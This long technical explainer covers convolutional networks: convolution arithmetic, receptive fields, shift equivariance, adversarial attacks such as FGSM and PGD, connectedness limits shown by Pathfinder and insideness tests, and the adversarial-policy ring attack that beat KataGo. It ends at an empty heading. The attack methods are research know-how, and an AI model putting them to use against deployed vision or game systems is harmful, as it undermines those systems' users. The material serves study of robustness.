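# Structural weaknesses of convolutional neural networks and the attacks that use them

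## How a convolutional network works and how it is attacked

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network that processes an image by sliding small grids of numbers across it, using the same numbers at every position. Researchers built such networks for character recognition in the 1990s. The design became standard in computer vision after 2012, when a deep CNN beat all earlier methods on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Reusing the numbers keeps the network small and suits photographs, because the same object can appear anywhere in the frame. It also fixes in advance how the network can combine distant parts of an image, how the output responds when the image moves or turns, and what happens at the border. Attackers can exploit some of these properties, though other failures of CNNs have little to do with convolution.

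### One convolution by hand

A convolutional layer takes a grid of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and a smaller grid of weights, the kernel. It lays the kernel over one corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, writes the sum into an output grid, and moves on by one position. Take a 5×5 image of the corner of a bright square (0 is dark, 1 is bright) and a 3×3 kernel that subtracts the column on its left from the column on its right:

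$$f=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad w=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

With the kernel in the top left corner, the top row of products adds up to 0. The middle row gives (−1)·0 + 0·0 + 1·1 = 1, and so does the bottom row, so the first output is 2. The nine possible placements give

$$f\star w=\begin{bmatrix}2&2&0\\3&3&0\\3&3&0\end{bmatrix}$$

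The output is large where dark turns to bright from left to right and zero where the brightness is even, so this kernel detects vertical edges. In a real network, training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on labelled examples.

A convolution uses far fewer weights than a fully connected layer, even for a tiny input. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write a convolution that turns a 4×4 input into a 2×2 output as a matrix with 64 entries. In a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input, all 64 entries would be independent weights. The convolution has only nine weights, which recur in every row, and the remaining entries are zero.

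### From one layer to a network

A colour image consists of three grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A kernel has a separate 3×3 slice for each channel, and the layer adds the three results. Each kernel produces one output grid, called a feature map. A layer with 64 kernels therefore produces 64 maps, which become the input channels of the next layer. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to every number, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger linear filter.

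The kernel can also move by more than one position at a time. With a stride of 2, the example above keeps only the four corner values of its output: 2, 0, 3 and 0. Dumoulin and Visin point out that this is the same as computing every position and then discarding some of the results, so stride is a form of downsampling. Pooling layers also downsample. They slide a window over each feature map, usually with a stride of 2, and output the window's largest value (max pooling) or its average (average pooling).

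Border pixels need separate treatment, because a kernel centred on one of them hangs over the edge. The usual remedy is zero padding, a frame of zeros around the image. In general, an input of width *i*, a kernel of width *k*, a stride *s* and a padding *p* give an output of width

$$o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1,$$

so one ring of zeros keeps the 5×5 example at 5×5. The zeros are not neutral, though. On the right side of that image, the kernel now subtracts a bright column from a column of padding and outputs −3, an edge response where the picture has no edge. Circular padding avoids this kind of artificial frame by filling the missing positions with pixels from the opposite side, as if the image wrapped around.

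After the last convolution, the network has to turn a stack of feature maps into one answer. Early CNNs fed every position of every map into fully connected layers. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed global average pooling, where the network averages each feature map over all positions and classifies from those averages alone. The averaging has no weights to fit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network had an error of 10.41% with global average pooling and 11.59% with a fully connected layer in its place. However, the averages only show how strongly a feature is present, not where it is.

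How much of the image can one number in a late feature map depend on? The region that can affect it at all is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute its width by working backwards from the last layer. Let *r(l)* be the number of neighbouring positions in the output of layer *l* that feed into one final unit, with *r* = 1 at the last layer. Those positions come from kernel placements that start *s* apart, and the last placement extends over *k* inputs, which gives

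$$r_{l-1}=s_l\,r_l+(k_l-s_l).$$

A small network might apply a 3×3 convolution, then 2×2 max pooling with stride 2, then another 3×3 convolution. Working backwards, one final unit depends on a region of width 1·1 + (3 − 1) = 3 in the input to the last convolution, 2·3 + (2 − 2) = 6 in the input to the pooling layer, and 1·6 + (3 − 1) = 8 in the image. The unit therefore depends on an 8×8 region of the image. If the pooling layer had a stride of 1, the region would be 6×6.

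Real networks have many more layers. Araujo and colleagues calculated a receptive field of 212 pixels for VGG-16 (2014) and 483 pixels for ResNet-50 (2015), the latter more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images that such networks usually take. These figures are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with a non-negligible effect fill only a fraction of the region.

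### Equivariance and invariance

Two properties describe what a network does when its input moves. Write *T* for a transformation of the image, such as a shift by three pixels, and Φ for a layer or a whole network. In the notation of Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Φ is equivariant if

$$\Phi(T x)=T'\,\Phi(x),$$

where *T′* is a corresponding transformation of the features. It is invariant if

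$$\Phi(T x)=\Phi(x).$$

When a face shifts within a photograph, a map of where the eyes are should shift with it (equivariance), and the label "face" should stay the same (invariance).

Convolution with stride 1 and circular padding is exactly equivariant to shifts, and the proof takes one line. Consider a single row of *N* pixels and count positions around a ring, so that position *N* is position 0 again. The convolution is $(f\star w)(x)=\sum_j w(j)\,f(x+j)$, and shifting the row by *t* gives $(T_tf)(x)=f(x-t)$. Then

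$$(T_tf\star w)(x)=\sum_j w(j)\,f(x+j-t)=(f\star w)(x-t)=T_t(f\star w)(x).$$

Shifting an input and then convolving it gives the same result as convolving it and then shifting the output. For images, the same argument applies along each axis. The ReLU preserves this property because it acts on each position separately, so a stack of convolution and ReLU layers is equivariant to shifts. Global average pooling then makes the result invariant, since a shift only reorders the terms of the average.

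Ordinary CNNs break the conditions of this proof in two ways. With zero padding, a shift pushes pixels off one side and brings new content in at the other, so the equality fails near the border. Stride causes a larger failure, as an example from *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) shows. Max pooling the signal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on over pairs with stride 2 yields 1, 3, 5. If the signal moves along by one place, the same layer yields 2, 4, 6, which is not a shifted copy of the first output. In 2016, Dumoulin and Visin wrote that pooling provides invariance to small translations, and most of the field assumed the same. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) reviews the work that overturned this assumption.

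According to *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a CNN with circular padding and global pooling is still invariant to shifts by any multiple of the product of its strides. Araujo and colleagues give that product as 32 for ResNet-50. So even with circular padding, ResNet-50's architecture guarantees an unchanged output for only one in 32 horizontal shifts, or one in 1,024 shifts when the image can move along both axes. For all other shifts, stability depends on what the network learned in training.

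No such guarantee holds for rotations. If the example image is rotated by 90 degrees, its vertical edge becomes horizontal, and the kernel outputs zero along it. Cohen and Welling prove in general that convolving a rotated image with a kernel gives the same result as convolving the original image with the kernel rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. An ordinary CNN can therefore handle rotation only as far as it has learned rotated copies of its kernels.

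### The vision transformer as a comparison

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), the usual point of comparison for CNNs. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image yields 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The layers that follow use attention. For every patch, the model computes a weight for every other patch and mixes in their information according to those weights, so even the first layer can relate opposite corners of the image. The model has very little built-in knowledge of images and must learn even which patches are neighbours. When trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, ViTs scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. When trained on 303 million pictures,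 the largest ViT reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large CNN trained on the same data.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs, usually by a change that would not mislead a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported such inputs for deep networks. To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change δ that the attacker may make, and measure it with a norm. The two common ones are

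$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images. Which of two changes counts as larger can depend on the measure used. A 224×224 colour image holds 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit file, gives a distance of 0.004 in L-infinity but about 1.5 in L2. Switching one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both.

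Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker has only limited access, for instance to its answers. These terms come from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises the taxonomy.

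The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *L* the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows whether the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute its success to many small effects adding up. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the attack shifts the output by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only ε. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 5.9. Deep networks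 are not linear, but they behave linearly enough near a given image for the method to work. At ε = 0.1, FGSM raised a convolutional network's error rate on CIFAR-10 to 87.15%.

FGSM was built for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and one big step can overshoot or stop short. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

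$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is α, *S* is the set of allowed changes, and the projection Π brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For L-infinity, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From these experiments they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they did not rule out rare, stronger examples.

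A universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes a model to make errors on many inputs. A patch attack changes the pixels in a small region of the image by any amount and leaves the rest alone. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on a model they have and then uses it on another that they cannot inspect. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them.

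Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in the form that most later work follows:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, in practice PGD run on each batch of training images, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. The inner attack has to be strong, because networks trained against FGSM with a large budget fitted that one attack and had no resistance to PGD. In 2017, PGD training on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, produced a network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Ordinary training of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images, so PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, a trade-off that has shaped later research.

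### Three possible sources of a weakness

When a CNN fails, the cause may lie in its architecture, training data or training method. Researchers can identify the cause by changing one of these and holding the other two fixed.

The sensitivity to shifts that stride causes comes from the architecture itself. Chaman and Dokmanić replaced the fixed sampling grid of strided layers with one chosen based on the image's content. With circular padding, the network's output then stayed the same when the image was shifted, even before training. The common alternative is to train on randomly shifted copies of images, but the benefit does not carry over to kinds of images missing from the training set.

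Mądry and colleagues' work on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gives the cleanest comparison of training methods. A small CNN with ordinary training had 99.2% accuracy on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. The same design, adversarially trained on the same digits, had 95.6% under FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that a linear classifier, which has no convolutions, misclassified 99.9% of FGSM examples made from such digits. Adversarial examples therefore do not depend on convolution, though it may still affect how small the perturbations can be, what patterns they take and how well they transfer.

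The three sources also interact. Training against PGD protected a large network, but when Mądry and colleagues used it on very small networks, those networks assigned every image to the same class. The ViT results reverse with the amount of training data, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that the training schedule and optimiser, as well as the architecture, may affect how efficiently a model trains. A difference in attack success between a published CNN and a published transformer is therefore weak evidence about convolution unless the two models had the same data, similar training and roughly the same size.

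## How far a convolutional network can relate parts of an image

Most of the receptive field of ResNet-50's last layer has almost no influence on the output, although in theory the layer can relate any two points in a photograph. Luo and colleagues showed mathematically that influence spreads through a stack of convolutions like a random walk.

### Influence as a random walk

One measure of a pixel's influence on an output unit is the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. The simplest case is a network of *n* layers with stride 1, one channel, no nonlinearity and equal weights in every *k*×*k* kernel. Such a kernel averages along rows and then along columns, so the analysis can follow a single row of pixels.

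Start at the output and work backwards. With *k* = 3, the output depends equally on three units in the layer below: the one to the left, the one directly beneath and the one to the right. Each of those depends equally on three more. A pixel's influence is the share of all these paths that end on it. After three layers there are 27 paths, and they end on seven pixels in the proportions

$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1.$$

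Seven paths lead to the central pixel, but only one leads to each edge pixel, because a path to the edge has to step in the same direction every time.

These shares are also the probabilities of where a walker ends up after *n* independent random steps. A step that is equally likely to land on any of *k* neighbouring positions has a variance of (*k*² − 1)/12, and the variances of independent steps add up. The standard deviation of the influence is therefore

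$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}},$$

and for large *n* its shape approaches a bell curve.

For 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, the theoretical receptive field is 1 + 20 · 2 = 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence along each axis is only σ = √(20 · 8/12) ≈ 3.7 pixels. About 95% of the influence along each axis falls within two standard deviations of the centre, a strip about 15 pixels wide. A 15×15 square covers only 13% of the field's area. Of the 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) paths along a row, only one leads to a given position at the very edge.

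Adding layers widens the effective receptive field slowly. Going from 20 to 80 layers increases the theoretical field to 161 pixels but only doubles σ, the standard deviation of the effective field, to 7.3 pixels. In a network of *n* layers, the effective field's width grows in proportion to √*n*, and its share of the theoretical field shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The result also holds when the weights are random, which is more realistic than assuming they are equal. The derivative then has a mean of zero, and its variance follows the same bell shape across the input. Under some simplifying assumptions, the ReLU changes the result only by a constant factor. Luo and colleagues measured randomly initialised networks and found that the effective width grew with depth to the power 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5. These results describe networks before training, when the weights are still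 independent of each other.

### What widens the field and what narrows it

Stride extends a network's reach because, after a layer with stride 2, moving one position in any later layer covers two pixels of the image. Dilation extends it by spreading a kernel's weights apart, so that a 3×3 kernel with a dilation factor of 4 is nine pixels across. Luo and colleagues replaced three layers of an ordinary 15-layer network with stride-2 convolutions in one test and with convolutions dilated by 2, 4 and 8 in another. Both changes considerably widened the effective receptive field. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output as in ResNets, narrow it because they let many paths pass through a layer without shifting position.

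Training also widens the effective field. In a ResNet for labelling street scenes, which had a theoretical field of 505 pixels, the effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. Another ResNet, trained on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, had a theoretical field of 74 pixels, but its effective field did not fill the image even after training. It still classified 89% of test images correctly, so classifying small photographs evidently does not require a large effective field.

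Luo and colleagues calculated that non-negative weights spread influence furthest when all the weight is on the four corners of the kernel. In the 20-layer example, this raises σ only from 3.7 to 4.5 pixels, and σ still grows with √*n*.

How a trained network uses its receptive field matters as much as the field's width. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) found that many kernels drift towards uniform weights, which makes their layers act like average pooling. This happened in every layer except the first of a VGG network trained on ImageNet. They also trained networks on a toy task, classifying images by whether two bright pixels were more than a set distance apart. The networks solved it by pooling over windows about that wide, so that each unit could detect whether its window contained none, one or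 both of the pixels. A CNN can therefore relate distant points, but it does so by discarding their exact positions. This loss is harmless for recognising a cat but makes it harder to separate two thin lines that run side by side.

### Why local evidence cannot settle connectedness

Before deep learning, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* how far "local" properties can support judgements about a figure's "global" character. Small neighbourhoods are enough to tell a line drawing from other pictures, because a line drawing has no interior points. They suspected that small neighbourhoods are not enough to tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, and in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* they proved this for a class of machines called diameter-limited perceptrons.

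Such a machine processes the figure through any number of windows, each no wider than a diameter *d*. It can compute any function of what is inside each window. It then adds up the weighted results and outputs "connected" if the total exceeds a threshold θ.

Four figures are enough for the proof. Draw four parallel horizontal lines, much longer than *d*. At each end, join them in pairs in one of two ways: side by side (first with second, third with fourth) or nested (first with fourth, second with third). If both ends have the same pattern, the lines form two separate loops. If the ends differ, they form a single loop. No window can contain both ends, so the machine's total splits into a part *L* from windows that touch the left end, a part *R* from those that touch the right end, and a part *M* from all the others, which is the same for all four figures. With *s* for side by side and *n*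 for nested, correct answers on three of the figures require

$$L_s+M+R_s\le\theta,\qquad L_n+M+R_s>\theta,\qquad L_s+M+R_n>\theta.$$

Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives

$$L_n+M+R_n>\theta.$$

The machine therefore classifies the fourth figure as connected, although it consists of two loops, one inside the other. No choice of weights or windows avoids this error.

Perceptrons still cannot detect connectedness if the number of pixels in each window is limited instead of its diameter. According to Wang (2000), the number of pixels that a single detector must sense to decide connectedness grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of pixels in the image. Doroudi recalls in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* that perceptrons can detect connectedness if the figure is guaranteed to have no holes. This is because the number of pieces minus the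 number of holes equals the number of filled pixels, minus the number of pairs that share an edge, plus the number of filled 2×2 blocks. Each of these last three terms can be counted locally, and the total is zero for all four figures in the proof.

A CNN that ends in global average pooling and a linear classifier is a machine of this kind if its receptive field is too narrow to contain both ends of the figure, because its score is a weighted sum of features that are each computed from one window. More training data cannot help, because the network cannot represent the right answer.

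The proof does not apply to deep networks, because the receptive field of a unit in a late layer can include both ends of a curve. The network still has to carry information along the curve to that unit. At stride 1, a layer of 3×3 kernels moves a signal by one pixel, so following a curve step by step takes about as many layers as the curve has pixels, and a spiral can be many times longer than the image is wide. A larger stride reduces the number of layers needed but merges lines that are too close together for the coarser grid to separate. Convolutional Go programs face a similar problem when they evaluate a long ring of stones.

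### Pathfinder

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, built a benchmark called Pathfinder to test this difficulty. Each image is 150×150 pixels and contains two long dashed curves, shorter dashed curves as distractors, and two white circles. The circles mark the two ends of one curve in half the images and sit on different curves in the other half. The network has to classify whether a path connects the circles, and guessing is right half the time.

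The images are designed to rule out obvious shortcuts. The two long curves start close together so that the distance between the circles doesn't reveal the answer, and both kinds of image contain the same arrangement of curves and loose ends. Difficulty depends on the number of dashes in a long curve, which is 6, 9 or 14. Each length had 900,000 training images and 100,000 test images.

Fifteen feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers once, did badly. They had one, three or five main layers and kernels of 10×10 to 20×20, and some also used dilation or an operation that links distant positions directly. The one-layer networks worked only on the 6-dash curves and stayed at chance on the rest. Three layers were enough for 9-dash curves unless the kernels were small, but hardly helped with 14-dash curves. Among the five-layer networks, only the one with 20×20 kernels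 came close to solving the longest curves, and it learned slowly. Neither dilation nor the long-distance operation changed the overall pattern.

A small receptive field could by itself explain why the shallowest networks failed. At stride 1, an input layer with 7×7 kernels followed by a single layer of 10×10 to 20×20 kernels has a receptive field 16 to 26 pixels wide. Receptive field size does not explain the ResNet results. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 also failed, although ResNet-50's theoretical receptive field is over three times as wide as a Pathfinder image. Only the 152-layer ResNet solved the task.

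Three CNNs designed to label individual pixels (a fully convolutional network, a U-Net and a SegNet) learned all three lengths, so convolution does not rule out a solution. These networks were large, but Linsley and colleagues showed that a much smaller one could also learn the task. Their recurrent network, the hGRU, has a single main layer with 15×15 kernels and applies it to its own output several times, so influence travels further at each step without new weights. It approached perfect accuracy on all three lengths. The fully convolutional network needed about 200 times as many parameters for a similar result, the U-Net over 350 times and ResNet-152 nearly 1,000 times. The hGRU needed more steps for longer curves, using four for 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14.

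The networks had two passes through the training images, or four for the larger ones. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 failed to learn the task with that much training, but longer training might have changed the result.

### Inside or outside

*Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos, Štih and colleagues, 2021) provides a sharper test of what networks can represent and what they learn. Each image shows one closed curve that never crosses or touches itself, and the network has to mark each pixel that is not on the curve as inside or outside it. A network cannot memorise all the answers, because more than 10⁴⁷ different curves of this kind can be drawn in a 32×32 image.

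There are two classical ways to decide whether a pixel lies inside a closed curve, and Villalobos and colleagues proved that small networks can carry out both exactly. The first is to draw a ray from the pixel to the image border and count how often it crosses the curve. An odd number means the pixel is inside. For an image *N* pixels wide, this takes log₂*N* dilated layers with a single 3×3 kernel each, followed by two layers with 3*N*/2 kernels of size 1×1. At *N* = 32, there are five dilated layers, and 3*N*/2 is 48. The second works like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. It labels the border "outside" and spreads that label to neighbouring pixels, stopping at the curve. A recurrent convolutional network with one 3×3 kernel can do this for any image size if it runs for enough steps.

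Standard training found neither solution. Villalobos and colleagues trained several thousand networks on each of several datasets, each containing 95,000 curves of one family. The best dilated, recurrent and U-Net models labelled new curves of the same family almost perfectly but failed on curves of another family. Inside the dilated network, units had learned to detect features of the training curves, such as closely spaced parallel lines or the gap at the centre of a spiral. Training on more varied curves did not reliably help. When the dilated network was trained on two families together, its accuracy on each fell by more than six percentage points.

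Two other designs, a network built for the ray method and a one-layer recurrent network, did poorly even on their training images, although both can represent an exact solution. Training failed to find good weights for them, whereas for the dilated network it found weights that fitted the training curves but were wrong in general. More data of the same kind would probably not fix either problem.

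Training recurrent networks on smaller images did help. The paint-bucket method needs many steps on a large image, and training becomes unreliable when the error signal has to travel back through all of them. Villalobos and colleagues therefore trained on random curves in images of 18×18 pixels for one recurrent design and 14×14 for another, then ran the trained networks for more steps on 42×42 images. In every family, at least 80% of the images had every pixel correct. With large training images, the figure was below 40% for two of the three families. The network trained on small images had learned to spread the label from the border and stop at the curve, although it was never shown the intermediate steps. It is not yet known whether any change in training would lead feedforward networks to the ray method.

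### Larger kernels and other routes across the image

Larger kernels extend a network's reach by adding weights, whereas recurrence does so by adding computing time. One layer with a 41×41 kernel has the same theoretical field as 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, but the random-walk formula gives it a σ of √(1680/12) ≈ 11.8 pixels instead of 3.7. It needs 1,681 weights for each pair of input and output channels, compared with 180 for the 20 small kernels. On Pathfinder, Linsley and colleagues used fewer kernels in the networks with larger ones to keep the total number of weights equal, and the largest kernels still did best at five layers. This result doesn't show whether such kernels also make a network harder to attack.

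Another method, which takes less computation, is to rotate the feature maps between convolutions. Freddi, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Orthogonal Convolutions for Long-Range Integration of Features*, treat the feature maps as a block with dimensions of width, height and channels. An ordinary convolution is local in width and height but mixes all channels. Their CycleNet applies one ordinary convolution, then one that mixes all vertical positions, then one that mixes all horizontal positions. After these three layers, every output can depend on every pixel.

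CycleNet beat an ordinary CNN by a large margin on Pathfinder. The comparison is unusually well controlled, because the two networks have the same number of weights and differ only in the axes along which they convolve. The result is therefore good evidence that short reach limits networks of this size. However, CycleNet no longer treats all positions alike, and on ImageNet the best version kept ordinary convolutions in its early layers.

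Attention looks like the most direct remedy because it connects all patches from the first layer on, but the network still has to learn which of the many possible connections to use. The long-distance operation that made no difference on Pathfinder was related to attention and was placed in one layer of a small network.

Pretraining on ordinary images may supply some of the missing knowledge. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) examined a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. When the model was given a broken line to continue, one of its attention heads linked separate regions along the implied contour. This result comes from a single selected head, which might have linked the regions as much because they had similar orientation and appearance as because they formed a line.

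### Same or different

Deciding whether two distant patterns match is closely related to deciding whether a figure is connected. Each of the four figures in Minsky and Papert's argument is connected exactly when its two ends differ, so a machine that only adds up results from small windows cannot compare the ends either. Adding layers removes this limit in principle, but Linsley and colleagues noted in 2018, citing experiments by Kim, Ricci and Serre, that CNNs fall short of people on routine visual tasks such as same-different judgements.

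Large models that are not limited to local windows also have trouble with comparisons. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested multimodal language models, which take both text and images, on 17 visual tasks. In two of these, the model had to list where two panels differed. Across 18 runs with five models at various levels of reasoning effort, the models missed 73% to 100% of the real differences. They rarely reported a difference where there was none, with false-alarm rates of 0% to 21%. Some runs answered "none" almost every time. Three people, given the same five items per task, averaged 4.3 correct on one task and 4.7 on the other.

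Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards answering "same" when a model cannot resolve the details. The models turn an image into a sequence of vectors and can shift attention among them while reasoning, so a narrow receptive field is unlikely to be the cause.

### Line tracing in 2026

Networks trained to solve the original Pathfinder puzzle have been able to do so since 2018. The recent results are for general-purpose models, which have to trace lines without having trained on that puzzle. These results vary a great deal with the kind of image.

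Zhang and colleagues' tasks from July 2026, which are among the harder ones, include mazes, chains of arrows and tangled ropes, all rendered to look like photographs. The five tracing tasks have five items each. Of these 25 items, GPT-5.5 solved one, Claude Fable 5 solved none, and people solved all. In the three tasks that require an ordered list of what a path meets, the models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. When the models could write and run their own image-processing code, Fable 5 solved 10 of the 25 items, but GPT-5.5 still solved only one.

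By November, newer models were doing much better on plainer puzzles. On line tracing in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of items and Qwen-3.8-Max 80%, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 28%. Counting an item as solved if at least one of three attempts was right raises these scores, while the removal of questions that models already answered reliably lowers them.

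Models still have difficulty following curves that cross. In *Visual Scaffolding*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew curves that intersect but never branch and asked models to match up their ends. When the number of curves rose from three to six or seven, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85% to 30%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 66.7% to 3.3%. Distinct colours can hide the problem. In *Where To Look?* (2026), a vision-language model could not reliably follow even two interleaved strings of the same colour, but did better when each string had its own colour.

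*Seeing the Invisible* (2026) tests models on a task loosely related to Pathfinder. The models judge from a floor plan whether a radio signal has a direct path or one that passes through only one wall. GPT-6 Astra was right in 76.5% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 61.8%, though both predicted the overall strength of the radio field correctly about nine times in ten. Most of the other models gave nearly the same answer every time.

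Shao and colleagues also tried to teach a model to trace paths. They trained an open model with four billion parameters on 40,000 worked examples and added a mechanism that lets it retrieve image features again while it reasons. This mechanism accounts for about 2% of the model's parameters. The model scored 72.5% on their curves, compared with 68.9% overall for GPT-5.5.

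## The attack on Go programs through ring-shaped groups

In the board game Go, players capture stones in connected groups, so a program has to work out which distant stones belong to the same group. The convolutional networks in the strongest programs do this well in ordinary positions, but they make serious errors when a group closes into a large ring. Much weaker opponents have exploited these errors to beat the programs.

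Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19×19. Stones of one colour next to each other along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. When two opposing groups enclose each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually survives. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. In modern programs, a network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search plays out those moves and evaluates the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

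### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their adversary, like any player, could only place stones or pass. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, which ruled out gradient attacks such as PGD.

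KataGo learned by playing against itself, but Wang and colleagues trained a new network, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. A network with random weights would lose almost every game against a strong opponent and learn little, so training began against an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

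The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues closed the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, and it learned the ring attack.

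In a typical game, the adversary builds a group in KataGo's area, KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary meanwhile encloses the ring from outside and fills its liberties. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The adversary's win rate fell to 72% over 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

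The adversary trained by Wang and colleagues beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness. It is not a stronger player overall, because it loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs should win practically no games against such opponents. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. It won these games by capturing a ring.

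The low rates probably have more to do with how hard it is to lure each program into a ring than with how well the programs judge one. David Wu, who created KataGo, tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions that already contained rings, and all three misjudged them badly.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it without help from a computer. On an online Go server he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the ring as a transfer attack to beat more programs, including Tencent's closed-source program FineArt.

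### Wu's explanation: liberties that go round in circles

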